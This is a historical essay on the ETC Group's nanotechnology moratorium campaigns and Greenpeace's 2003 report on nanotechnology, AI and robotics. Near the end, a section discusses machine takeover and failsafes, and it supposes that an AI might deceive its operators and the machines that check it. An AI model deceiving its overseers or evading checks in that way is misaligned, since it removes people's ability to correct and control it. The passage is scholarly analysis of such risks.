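ETC stands for "erosion, technology and concentration", the last referring to corporate power. Under its earlier name, RAFI, the group had spent years opposing biotechnology companies on behalf of farmers in poor countries. *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (Feder, 2003), a New York Times article, credits the group with facing down Monsanto and other chemical companies in the 1990s over plants engineered to produce sterile seeds. The group had seven employees and an annual budget of about $525,000. Its executive director, Pat Mooney, had dropped out of high school and had no research credentials in nanotechnology.

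Mooney's group thought nanotechnology was following the same path as biotechnology. In 1987 it and Sweden's Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation held a seminar on biotechnology in Bogève, France, for activists, many of whom were slow to believe that companies would move genes between species. The two organisations held a similar seminar on nanotechnology in Uppsala in 2001. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003), the main statement of its case, recalls that people who had been through the biotechnology debate understood the issues quickly. In the 1980s scientists had often told them that genetic engineering would fail outside the laboratory, yet by 2002 farmers were growing modified crops on 55 million hectares. The group concluded that "it is not necessary to get it right to get it to market".

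That warning is sensible for products that companies are close to selling, but much less useful for a machine that nobody knows how to build. *The Big Down* reprints forecasts that *Wired* collected from five specialists in 1995. They expected the first molecular assembler between 2000 and 2025, but all of their dates have passed without one.

### Four steps down

Mooney began handing out *The Big Down* in January 2003 at the World Social Forum in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The 80-page report divides nanotechnology, which the group preferred to call "atomtech", into four steps.

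About 140 companies were already taking the first step, making nanoparticles for sunscreens, paints and stain-resistant fabrics, or carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads of pure carbon far stronger than steel. Small particles are useful partly because they have a large surface area for their mass. A gram of spheres of density *ρ* and diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/(*ρd*), so shrinking the particles from 1,000 nanometres to 10 gives 100 times as much surface for chemical reactions. ETC Group cites the same hundredfold increase in the reactivity of catalysts. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects can also change a material's colour or make an insulator conduct. The group feared that particles with such new properties would also have new effects in the body.

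The second step was nanofabrication, or getting such particles to assemble themselves into tiny circuits and sensors. The group said little about it except that some of these devices would go into patients.

The third step, molecular manufacturing, would build objects atom by atom with the assemblers that McKibben feared, some of which might copy themselves. Copying would be necessary because atoms are so small that a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram, while a trillion such machines would need about 14 hours. The danger also comes from copying. In an example from Eric Drexler that ETC Group repeats, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into more than 68 billion. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth.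 The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every machine always finds the materials and energy it needs, which has never been true of any living thing.

*The Big Down* also reports the opposing view of Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. He thought self-copying machines were physically impossible. The group did not try to settle the dispute. It added that even if invisible machines worked as intended, people could use them to spy on dissidents, or might release them to repair the ozone layer instead of dealing with pollution.

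The fourth step would merge living and non-living matter. A team led by Carlo Montemagno had already attached a motor protein from a bacterium to a metal propeller 750 nanometres long and made it turn. The ETC Group expected such work to lead to new weapons, uncontrollable organisms and enhanced humans. It was alarmed by a workshop that two US government agencies had sponsored in December 2001 on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to improve human performance. It asked what would happen to the rights of people who refused enhancement or could not afford it if enhancement became normal. McKibben had a similar fear about competition among parents, but the group took its argument from disability rights, and in particular from Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist on its board who had written one of the few critical chapters in the workshop's report.

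### What the group wanted to stop

The group's demands grew over nine months:

| Date | What should stop | What should happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Commercial production of new nanomaterials | A global evaluation of their social, health and environmental effects |
| January 2003 | The same, and all work on molecular manufacturing, including in laboratories | The same evaluation, and broad public assessment of molecular manufacturing |
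| Early 2003 | Laboratory research on new nanoparticles | Scientists agree on safety protocols |
| April 2003 | Synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and in products | Governments make the moratorium mandatory and negotiate a treaty |

ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) addressed the first demand for a moratorium to the heads of state about to meet at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, but they did not act on it. ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), a newsletter that followed *The Big Down*, extended the proposed halt to laboratories and asked researchers to adopt it voluntarily. By April the group had given up on a voluntary halt, and its *Size Matters!* (2003) called for governments to impose a moratorium.

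The request in *Green Goo* was the most practical of these. It covered only new particles, so toxicologists could have gone on testing existing ones. Scientists could also have ended the moratorium themselves by agreeing on safe working methods, as biologists did after their pause on gene-splicing in the 1970s. The April version was harder to defend because, read literally, it would have made the samples toxicologists needed difficult to produce, while the group was complaining that nobody had tested the particles.

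It is also unclear what would have ended the commercial moratorium. A few years of experiments might have been enough to show whether a particle damaged lungs, but the group also wanted to assess social and economic effects. According to one of the "laws" in *The Big Down*, people need a full generation to understand what a new technology does, so an evaluation on those terms could hardly finish before the 2030s. By setting no end date, the group avoided the flaw that Hope Shand had found in the five-year halt on cloning, but companies could reasonably suspect that the moratorium would never end.

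The ETC Group's demand about molecular manufacturing had a different basis. There were no such machines to test, so the group asked for a public decision about whether to try to build one. This would have disrupted little research in 2003, because hardly any laboratories were trying.

### The evidence about nanoparticles

The group's interest in toxicology came from a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency in March 2002. Mark Wiesner, an engineer at Rice University, told officials that nanoparticles were accumulating in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells took them up. He wondered whether carbon nanotubes were a great advance or "the next asbestos", because they resemble asbestos fibres in shape. According to ETC Group, he did not think they posed much threat yet, since they tend to clump together, but researchers were working on ways to separate them. Silvana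 Fiorito, an immunologist in Montpellier, had found in preliminary work that cells mounted a defence against specks of graphite a thousand nanometres wide, but not against nanotubes or carbon balls.

The ETC Group said its main worry was uncertainty, and none of this evidence proved that any product was dangerous. Vicki Colvin, who directed the centre at Rice where Wiesner worked, had found no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

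Regulators were not filling the gap. The US Food and Drug Administration had treated nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreens as a grade of an ingredient it had already approved. But manufacturers wanted the smaller particles because they behaved differently from the larger ones, appearing transparent instead of white. The group complained that companies described their materials as new in patent applications but told regulators they were not. This was its best argument, and it did not depend on any particular study finding harm.

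ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) reported all three studies of nanotubes in animals' lungs that existed by April 2003. Researchers in Warsaw had put nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs, seen no harm after four weeks, and declared a health risk unlikely. A NASA team found nanotubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. A DuPont laboratory found them less toxic than quartz, with effects that seemed to fade after two months. All three teams put the nanotubes directly into the airways, which is a poor imitation of breathing, and no study lasted longer than 90 days. ETC Group's summary was fair, but its conclusion that a moratorium was "the only reasonable policy response" did not follow, because protective equipment for workers and compulsory testing were also reasonable responses.

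The group also commissioned a review from Vyvyan Howard, a pathologist at the University of Liverpool. Howard looked at 27 studies published since 1984 and concluded that a particle's size appeared to matter much more than what it was made of, according to a news report in Slashdot's *Nanoscale Particles A Health Hazard?*. He made the same point in Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology*. The group's own paper noted more cautiously that scientists had not clearly separated the effects of size and composition.

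Later research has supported some of these worries and not others. In 2008 British scientists injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled nanotubes did not have this effect. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. European safety advisers concluded in 2013 that nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen posed no risk on healthy or sunburnt skin, but they advised against using it in products that people might inhale. A general moratorium would have delayed both nanotubes and nanoscale sunscreens until research had distinguished their risks.

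### Green goo

By 2003 many people had heard of grey goo, the swarm of self-copying machines in Drexler's example, partly through Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. ETC Group thought an accident with living things was more likely, because bacteria already copy themselves and engineers would not need to invent a machine that does. The group expected companies to adapt organisms to industrial work and then lose control of them, and called the result "green goo".

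The ETC Group based its argument on the record of genetically modified crops. In December 2002 the US government had fined the company ProdiGene $250,000 after maize engineered to produce a pig vaccine contaminated 500,000 bushels of soybeans. The group asked how companies would contain a microbe with manufactured parts if they could not keep maize in a field.

Most of the ETC Group's examples could not reproduce, which was a problem for its argument. Montemagno's propeller had a protein taken from a bacterium but none of the bacterium's means of reproducing. Plastics with dirt-eating enzymes and aircraft wings with proteins that might glue a crack could not reproduce either. The examples that could were engineered microbes, which were biotechnology whether or not nanotechnology was involved. The geneticist Craig Venter, for instance, had a $3 million government grant to build a bacterium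 with an artificial chromosome.

The group could also be careless with numbers. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) warned that adding a fifth letter to DNA's four would raise the number of possible arrangements from 256 to 3,125, but the first figure counts sequences of four letters and the second counts sequences of five. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the number of possible groups would rise from 64 to 125.

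Still, the core of the argument has held up better than the examples. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Venter, warned in the journal Science against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in natural organisms. They feared that immune systems and predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread without control. They recommended that nobody make them unless new evidence showed that they were safe. They based this view on research in immunity and ecology, and there is no sign that they took it from the ETC Group.

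### A treaty for judging technologies

ETC Group wanted to avoid a separate fight over each new invention, so it proposed an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. Under this binding treaty, governments would monitor new technologies as they developed and assess their scientific, social and economic effects before they spread. The group also wanted a new UN centre to monitor corporate power. It complained that in the early 1990s the UN had closed its centre on transnational corporations and gutted its centre on science and technology, just before a decade of mergers and technological change. It proposed taking the treaty through the UN's agencies for food, health, labour and trade, and finally to the General Assembly.

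*The Big Down* does not specify who would vote after an evaluation, what standard a technology would have to meet, or whether the treaty could forbid anything. It does list questions for the evaluators: who owns the technology, who designed it and for whose benefit, whether there are alternatives, who pays if it does harm, and whether anyone can recall it. These are good questions, but a technology could get bad answers to several of them and still be worth having. Private companies designed the first personal computers for profit, for example, and nobody could have recalled them.

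Safety was only part of the group's concern. *The Big Down* argues that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance have made poor people poorer, at least at first, and warns that a few companies might come to own the basic processes for handling matter. The US patent office had already granted patents on the elements americium and curium in 1964. Mooney told Feder that nanotechnology was not evil and could probably do quite a bit of good. He thought the danger was that governments and public interest groups had too little say over it, an objection that would apply even if nanotubes were harmless.

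### Joy and the other watchdogs

The ETC Group knew Joy's essay but made limited use of it. *The Big Down* mentions his grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one of several ways to describe converging technologies, and its glossary names him among those who had warned of grey goo. *Green Goo* credits the *Wired* essay with bringing Drexler's vision to a wider public. None of these documents discusses relinquishment, Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of some knowledge. The group based its demands on the precautionary principle, which it had already used to oppose genetically modified crops.

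The ETC Group came closest to Joy's position on molecular manufacturing, where it wanted to halt laboratory work as well as products. But it would have let the work go ahead if the public understood and accepted it, whereas Joy doubted that anyone could handle the knowledge safely. The group also differed from Joy on intelligent machines, which it mentioned mostly as tools for surveillance and control by an elite.

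*The Big Down* lists five organisations that were watching nanotechnology: the ETC Group itself; Wolbring's centre on bioethics and disability; the Institute of Science in Society in London; the Science and Environmental Health Network, which had convened the Wingspread meeting on precaution; and Drexler's Foresight Institute. Foresight is a surprising choice, since it existed to prepare the world for molecular manufacturing, and the group called it "decidedly pro-nano". Greenpeace, which published its own study later in 2003, is not on the list. Neither are Friends of the Earth or the groups run by Hayes and Kimbrell, all of which had spent the previous year on cloning. The ETC Group explained that few organisations had published anything on nanotechnology, so it probably left these groups out because they had not yet done so.

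### The first replies

The strongest believers in molecular manufacturing also took the ETC Group most seriously. At first the Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* filed the group's 2002 demand under the "ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept." But Christine Peterson, the institute's president, told Feder in 2003 that Mooney was sincere and smart and that making fun of him was a mistake. When she once questioned his strategy of asking for a moratorium, he answered, "It gets people's attention," which suggests he did not expect to get everything he asked for.

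Foresight preferred voluntary guidelines, which advised designers to make machines that depended on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, and to program them to expire. The ETC Group mocked this advice, asking whether Foresight also wanted scientists to keep their antivirus software up to date. The group had a particular reason to dislike such machines, because they resembled the sterile seeds it had fought in the 1990s. The safeguards would make accidents less likely but would do little about someone who deliberately left them out.

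Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had just founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to study the same risks. They agreed that molecular manufacturing could be catastrophic, but thought it was coming anyway and that people could use it safely if good policies and institutions were ready first. ETC Group described them as avid proponents and pointed out that Treder was treasurer of the World Transhumanist Association. In a paper on the precautionary principle, Phoenix and Treder distinguished a strict version, which forbids anything that might be risky, from an active one, which calls for finding the least risky course and taking responsibility for it. They argued that a halt in cautious countries would leave the work to less cautious ones, and they favoured a single, closely controlled international programme.

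Their objection would be serious if several countries were close to success. In 2003 none was, so a pause would have given nobody an advantage. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler also argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, since desktop-sized factories could make the same products. This made grey goo an unlikely accident, though they accepted that somebody might build it deliberately.

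Mihail Roco, who headed the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, called the ETC Group "nonscientific" and said it fought against technology, according to the Taipei Times. Roco and others argued that a research moratorium would slow the study of nanoparticles, including natural ones, and delay medical and environmental benefits. Roco was right about the research moratorium, but his assurance that officials were already dealing with the risks is less convincing. By the group's figures, 2.9 percent of the initiative's $710 million budget went to environmental implications, and some of that paid for useful applications such as cleaning up pollution.

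Scientists closer to the evidence mostly took a middle position. Kevin Ausman, of the Rice centre, credited the group with being the first non-scientists to raise the toxicity of nanomaterials, but regretted that it had mixed this with science fiction such as green goo. Colvin warned a House committee in April 2003 that unforeseen health effects had destroyed industries before, citing asbestos and DDT. She also told an interviewer that she used the new sunscreens and did not worry much about them, because diseases caused by particles usually develop in heavily exposed workers.

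In November 2003, Congress passed a law to fund nanotechnology research, and President Bush signed it in December. The law did not include a moratorium, but it ordered a study of the technology's responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines and its use in artificial intelligence.

### Prince Charles and the Royal Society

At the end of April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology and wanted the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to discuss it. Tabloids put grey goo on their front pages. Ian Gibson, a Labour member of parliament, advised the prince to stick to subjects like modern architecture. ETC Group had not spoken to the prince, but it noted reports that he had acted after reading *The Big Down*.

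The ETC Group complained that the industry was using grey goo as a straw man to avoid talking about toxic particles and altered organisms. The complaint was only partly fair, since the group's own newsletter had called grey goo "plausible" a few months earlier, and *Nanotech Un-gooed!* went on to argue that self-copying machines were closer than the industry admitted. Prince Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo".

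In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a full study of nanotechnology. The working group, under the engineer Ann Dowling, included Jonathon Porritt, a former director of Friends of the Earth. During the study, the ETC Group kept calling for a moratorium. Its press release of 9 July, *Nanotech* (2004), claimed that governments on both sides of the Atlantic were reluctantly admitting that their safety rules might not cover nanoscale materials.

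The academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* three weeks later. They saw no case for a moratorium on laboratory or commercial production of nanomaterials, as long as governments introduced suitable regulation and funded research. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future.

Although the academies rejected a conditional halt for the industry as a whole, their recommendations went a long way towards meeting the ETC Group's first demand. They said that factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous, and that people should avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible. They also wanted regulators to treat them as new substances, and independent scientists to assess them before companies put them in consumer products. Some engineers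 hoped to clean polluted soil and water with loose nanoparticles, but the academies recommended prohibiting this until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### From a moratorium to labels and data

The ETC Group kept calling for a moratorium, and in 2006 an incident in Germany seemed to support its case. About 100 people had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the group renewed its call. German officials then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The episode was embarrassing, but it showed that nobody could tell from a label whether a product contained them.

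In July 2007 more than 40 organisations published *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials*. Kimbrell's International Center for Technology Assessment convened them, and the signers included the ETC Group, Friends of the Earth and large American trade unions. The eight principles were a precautionary foundation, mandatory rules specific to nanotechnology, protection of workers and the public, protection of the environment, openness, public participation, attention to wider social effects, and liability for manufacturers. The signers rejected voluntary schemes, and the British experience supported their position, since a voluntary scheme that began there in 2006 attracted only about a dozen submissions in two years.

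The principles would have kept untested materials off the market, but they did not ask for a general moratorium. For a company with no test data, the effect would have been the same, except that the company could end the halt for its own product by testing it. This was a better demand than the one in *The Big Down* because it was clearer about what manufacturers had to do, and because trade unions whose members worked with the materials could support it.

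European law moved in the same direction. Cosmetics makers in the European Union have had to mark nanomaterials on the label since 2013, and they must notify officials of many products six months before selling them. Food labels have carried a similar mark since December 2014, and since 2018 companies have needed authorisation to sell food made with engineered nanomaterials under updated novel food rules. Manufacturers who register a chemical have had to supply separate data on its nanoscale forms since 2020. The United States did less. Its main measure, in 2017, required companies to report once on the nanomaterials they made.

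It is hard to judge how much of this the campaigners caused. The Royal Society had recommended much of it, the European Parliament pressed for it, and European governments were already rewriting their rules on chemicals. The ETC Group can claim to have raised the toxicity question before any other campaigning organisation and, through the prince, to have helped bring about the British study. No government met the group's demands for a general moratorium or for restrictions on molecular manufacturing research, and the treaty it sought does not exist.

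### Synthetic biology and gene drives

The group applied the green goo argument to synthetic biology, the design of organisms with manufactured DNA. When Venter's institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome in May 2010, the group asked for a halt to the release and commercial use of such organisms. That October the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity urged caution about releases but did not ban them. In 2012 the ETC Group, Friends of the Earth and Kimbrell's centre published a call for a moratorium, with support from more than 100 organisations. The three groups also sought a ban on using synthetic biology to change the human genome, which combined the environmental case with the older one against redesigning people. Companies continued to sell ingredients made by engineered microbes.

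In December 2016 about 170 groups asked the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on gene drives. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive passes to nearly all of them, so a change made in a few mosquitoes could spread through a wild population. In 2018 the members agreed instead that governments should consider releases only after assessing the risks case by case and, where appropriate, seeking the consent of affected communities.

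The campaigners came closer to their goal in 2025. In August the military government of Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria, a project that aimed to eventually use gene drives and had just released modified mosquitoes that didn't carry one. In October the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. At the start of 2026 there was still no global moratorium, but nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild, partly because a reliable one is difficult to build.

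## Greenpeace's 2003 report on nanotechnology, AI and robotics

The ETC Group mentioned intelligent machines mostly as tools of surveillance. Greenpeace looked at them more closely in July 2003, when its British charitable trust published a report with 18 pages on artificial intelligence and robotics. This was an early case of a large environmental group considering whether machines might take over. The report's author thought they would not, and Greenpeace's chief scientist was no more worried.

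### The 2002 debates

In April and May 2002 Greenpeace and the magazine New Scientist held four public debates. The first, which Greenpeace's *genetic engineering* page dates to 16 April, was about genetic modification. According to Greenpeace's summary of the second (2002), the bioethicist John Harris said that children with enhanced sporting or musical abilities should be celebrated. Tom Shakespeare answered that genetic selection could make people less tolerant of traits they did not consider perfect.

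The third debate covered nanotechnology, AI and robotics. Greenpeace asked the speakers whether people would notice that they had handed control of their lives to their creations. Ian Pearson of the telecommunications company BT warned that a growing number of technologies could cause human extinction, and that they would be cheap enough for a suicidal teenager to work with. Joy had expressed a similar fear, but Pearson could easily have reached the idea independently.

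Pearson made bolder claims about AI. Hixson (2002), in *New Scientist Note*, copied some of his remarks to a transhumanist mailing list. Pearson had described a design that might be "50,000 million times smarter than the human brain", with a target date of 2010, and said the only infeasible part of the film *The Terminator* was that the people win. Hal Finney, another member of the list, suspected a transcription error and pointed to a forecast that computers would match people by 2015. Both dates proved too early, and claims like these made the subject easy to dismiss. One list member objected to people calling Pearson and Greenpeace Luddites, and someone replied that many transhumanists were already working to reduce the same dangers.

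According to Greenpeace, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, said in the last debate that it was right to put some research off-limits, including work that would be too easy to misuse. This was close to Joy's idea of relinquishment. In 2012 Rees helped found a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, including AI, so he is one of the few people who link this environmentalist platform to later worries about AI catastrophe.

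Greenpeace had trouble finding speakers for the debates because few people could give an overview of these technologies or their likely effects. It therefore commissioned an overview from Imperial College London.

### Parr's foreword and Arnall's text

*Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall 2003) surveyed the research, companies, funding and risks in nanotechnology, AI and robotics. Alexander Huw Arnall, who worked in Imperial College London's environmental policy group, relied on published sources and a few interviews. Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, wrote the foreword, which is a better guide to Greenpeace's own views than the rest of the report.

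The two men differed over how to handle nanotechnology. Arnall thought a moratorium imposed from outside would be "unpractical and probably damaging", because the field covered too many disciplines for anyone to define what a ban should include, and a ban might drive research underground. Parr was stricter about the new materials. He wrote that carbon nanotubes were already in cars and tennis rackets, with virtually no data on their toxicity, so these materials "should be considered hazardous until shown otherwise". He complained that only $500,000 of the $710 million American nanotechnology budget, about 0.07 percent, went to assessing environmental impact. The ETC Group put the share at 2.9 percent, presumably because it included research on environmental uses.

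By October 2003 Greenpeace had turned Parr's principle into a demand. On its nanotechnology web page, it called for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that this was safe. It took no position on nanotechnology as a whole, and hoped it might lead to cheap solar cells and very efficient lighting. The demand was much narrower than the ETC Group's, since laboratories and most factories could have kept operating. But Greenpeace did not define "release". If the term covered nanoparticles from sunscreen washing off in the sea, the moratorium would have taken one of the best-known nanotechnology products off the market.

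Parr also wanted ordinary people to help decide what scientists worked on, and suggested a citizens' jury to set priorities for nanotechnology. He thought the public accepted or rejected a technology largely because of who controlled it, who benefited and who took responsibility when it went wrong. Europeans had welcomed mobile phones but resisted genetically modified crops, and he expected them to resist parts of nanotechnology too.

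Arnall's references do not include Joy. Parr was more concerned about companies and governments than about the lone attackers Joy had feared. If a single virus writer or a biochemist with anthrax could cause huge problems, Parr asked, how much more damage could people with greater resources do? This concern helps to explain what he wrote about AI.

### Why Arnall expected no strong AI

Arnall distinguished between weak AI, which imitates some aspects of human behaviour, and strong AI, then the term for machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Weak AI was already used in video games, speech recognition and the detection of credit card fraud. He thought strong AI was a distant prospect at best.

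Two of his reasons came from philosophers. Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is largely know-how, like riding a bicycle, which people learn by doing and which is hard to turn into ones and zeros. John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows a rulebook to reply to Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The replies might be perfect, but the person would not understand them, and Searle thought computers also give answers without understanding them.

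Another reason came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who complained that software barely improved as computers got faster. Most AI programs followed hand-written rules, so they were only as clever as their programmers and often failed outside their own field. Robots could not reliably recognise ordinary objects, and Arnall thought it might take 30 to 40 years to give them anything like human hands. Humphrys, another researcher he cited, argued that a single AI in a laboratory would never develop very far, because intelligence needs a culture and repeated contact with others of the same kind.

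Arnall concluded that "we will not see full AI in our lives". Nobody could see how to get from the brittle programs of 2003 to human-level intelligence, which would require a long series of conceptual breakthroughs. He admitted that these were very difficult to timetable, but this undermines his forecast, because they could come within a lifetime.

Searle's argument does not support the forecast either, because it is about whether a machine could have a mind, and the risk of takeover depends on what a machine could do. The man in the room gives perfect answers, and a computer that could do as well might also plan a battle or defraud a bank, whether or not it understood anything.

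### The forecast after 23 years

Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, later overturned Arnall's forecast. He had thought them promising, but reported that they had come nowhere near replacing rule-based programs. They needed to do many calculations at once, while the computers of the day did one at a time, and nobody could follow their reasoning. Graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, have since solved the speed problem, but researchers still cannot fully follow the networks' reasoning.

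Neural networks also got around several other obstacles. Language models picked up a good deal of common sense from examples, without anyone writing it down as rules. They learned human culture by training on an enormous amount of human writing, a possibility Humphrys had not considered. They also improved as their makers gave them more computing power, so Lanier's complaint no longer applied.

By December 2026 the best models could converse fluently, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Arnall had defined the goal of strong AI as programs that could solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. The models are still uneven, particularly in open-ended research and physical work, so they arguably do not yet meet this definition. But his forecast covers the rest of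 his readers' lives, and most of the obstacles he based it on are gone. He was also badly wrong in expecting AI to keep struggling for funding.

Some of his narrower forecasts were more accurate. He expected automatic translation to mature in 10 to 15 years, and neural networks made it good enough for everyday use at roughly that time. He expected dexterous robots to take 30 to 40 years, a period that has not yet ended. Arnall was reporting what most AI researchers believed. Joy, who expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, was closer than either Arnall or Pearson.

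### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Parr thought it "far more likely" that people would use AI to spy on one another than that hyper-intelligent robots would seize power. The US Defense Department had set up an office called Total Information Awareness to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. A related programme was to piece together scattered evidence about people and organisations. Arnall relayed Hertzberg's call in The New Yorker to suspend that programme until Congress had reviewed it and safeguards were in place.

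This was the only halt to AI work that Arnall mentioned with any approval, and it concerned one government's use of the technology. Congress defunded the office in September 2003 after a much wider outcry about privacy, although intelligence agencies continued some of the work.

Arnall's other main worry was weapons. The United States hoped to field autonomous unmanned combat aircraft by 2008, and its planned missile defence system would have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Critics pointed out that nobody could test a missile shield realistically except in a war, so its makers could not find and correct mistakes through use. Gary Chapman, whom both Arnall and Parr quoted, objected to machines that would kill people "without human direction or supervision".

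### Albery's petition

Arnall spent about a page on machine takeover. He began with a letter that New Scientist had printed under the title "Robot Terror" in early 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Its writer, Nicholas Albery of the Institute for Social Inventions in London, was seeking signatures for a petition. He thought computers and robots more capable than the human brain would probably arrive early in the next millennium, "with the potential to act malevolently towards humans". He wanted politicians and scientific bodies to create an international commission to monitor and control work on AI.

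Arnall quoted the petition and then turned to scientists infuriated by such claims. Chris Malcolm, of Edinburgh University, called belief in a robot takeover dangerous and misleading. He thought people wrongly assumed that a machine with some of the attributes of a living creature must have all of them. Malcolm wrote that no matter how much intelligence an engineer adds to a word processor, it will not sulk and refuse to edit letters until its owner's spelling improves.

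Malcolm's criticism is fair to Albery, who did write about malevolence. Arnall similarly saw no reason to equate intelligence with aggression. But a machine might do great harm without being aggressive, by competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, as Nick Bostrom also argued in 2003.

Arnall relied on two researchers, Whitby and Oliver, for the main case against a machine takeover. They considered predictions of tyrannical machines coherent but wrong, because designers could use failsafes such as buddy systems (presumably machines that check one another), ethical programming and "humans as final arbitrators in decision making".

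How much protection these three safeguards would give depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If each fails once in a hundred times (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But a government in an arms race might leave out all three to make its weapons faster, and a machine clever enough to deceive its operators might also deceive the machines that check it. The chance of all three failing could then be close to the chance of one failing, which is one in a hundred.

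On the same page as the petition, Arnall had already observed that the new combat aircraft might take people out of the decision-making loop. He therefore could not safely assume the most important of these failsafes, that humans would remain the final arbitrators.

Whitby and Oliver thought two other outcomes more probable than tyranny. People might come to depend on AI, or humans and machines might evolve together until nobody could separate them. Failsafes offer little protection against dependence, because people would give up control willingly and gradually. Greenpeace had asked about this in its third debate, but Arnall did not pursue it and went on to consider whether an intelligent machine would have rights.

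### Precaution for particles but not for machines

Arnall and Parr discussed several dangers whose size nobody knew in 2003, and they treated them very differently:

| Danger | Situation in 2003 | Response from Arnall or Parr |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic nanoparticles | Some on sale, hardly any safety data | Treat as hazardous until shown otherwise |
| Self-copying nanomachines | None existed | Avoid even a slight risk of catastrophe; follow design guidelines |
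| AI surveillance | American programmes under way | Shut one programme down temporarily, as Hertzberg proposed |
| Autonomous weapons | In development | Moral objections, but no specific demand |
| Machine takeover | No strong AI existed | Fear "not to be well founded" |

There is good reason to treat nanoparticles and strong AI differently. A company that sells a nanoparticle can test it on animals and show the results to a regulator. In 2003 nobody was selling strong AI, so there was nothing to test and nobody to bear the burden of proof.

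That reason does not explain why the report treated strong AI differently from self-copying nanomachines, which did not exist either. Arnall thought an accident with the nanomachines was very unlikely but still wrote, citing the nanotechnology company Zyvex, that "even a slight risk of such a catastrophe is best avoided". Parr wanted people to handle anything that might copy itself with "immense care". Neither applied this reasoning to machines that might outthink people, and they treated the low probability of a catastrophe from those machines as a reason to move on.

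The commission Albery asked for would have cost little and could have begun by watching the field, so precaution would not have required a ban on AI research. Arnall argued only against the prediction behind the proposal and never explained what was wrong with the proposal itself. A commission with powers to control research might have done some harm in 2003, when there was little to control, but one that only monitored progress would have been hard to object to. It might also have noticed that neural networks were improving. The ETC Group's proposed treaty for evaluating new technologies would have included AI, and Greenpeace might have been expected to sympathise with the idea.

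This may be partly because AI did not look like an environmental problem. Arnall wrote that the short-term concerns about AI were mainly ethical, whereas those about nanotechnology included environmental risks. Greenpeace had spent decades on chemicals that spread and persist, and more recently on crops that could reproduce. It therefore knew how to respond to a new particle and had an obvious reason to worry about machines that might multiply in the wild. Arnall called for public debate about weak AI, though he doubted that it would influence the armed forces or companies. He thought the tools for debating strong AI did not yet exist.

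### The reception

The industry's first response was hostile. Small Times' *Greenpeace Wades Into Nano Debate With Report That Calls For Caution* (2003) quoted Mark Modzelewski, director of the NanoBusiness Alliance, calling Greenpeace's report "industrial terrorism". The journalist Howard Lovy thought this foolish. His Nanobot blog post *Nanotechnology industry takes Greenpeace's bait* (2003) pointed out that Modzelewski had behaved just as Greenpeace expected industry to, and that the report contained some sound advice.

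Lovy made his own criticisms in posts from the same month as Nanobot's *Don't hate me because I'm nano-beautiful* (2003). He thought Greenpeace was repeating its campaign against genetically modified crops. He argued that consumers had chosen stain-free trousers and the new sunscreens, whereas companies had often given them modified food without their informed consent. But few people who bought sunscreen knew that it contained nanoparticles, which weakens the comparison.

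He also thought Greenpeace had invoked precaution too early, because scientists did not "know enough" about nanoparticles "to even have a doubt". But the precautionary principle is meant for situations in which scientists know too little, and campaigners would hardly need it if they had to wait for evidence against a particular material.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose founders expected molecular manufacturing to arrive soon, was friendlier. In *CRN Offers Qualified Endorsement of Greenpeace Nanotech Report* (2003), the center supported the citizens' jury but argued that people use hazardous materials safely all the time, so regulators should decide case by case. In September it added a ten-page supplement on molecular nanotechnology, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Comments on Greenpeace Nanotech Report* (2003). None of these responses addressed Arnall's arguments about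 AI.

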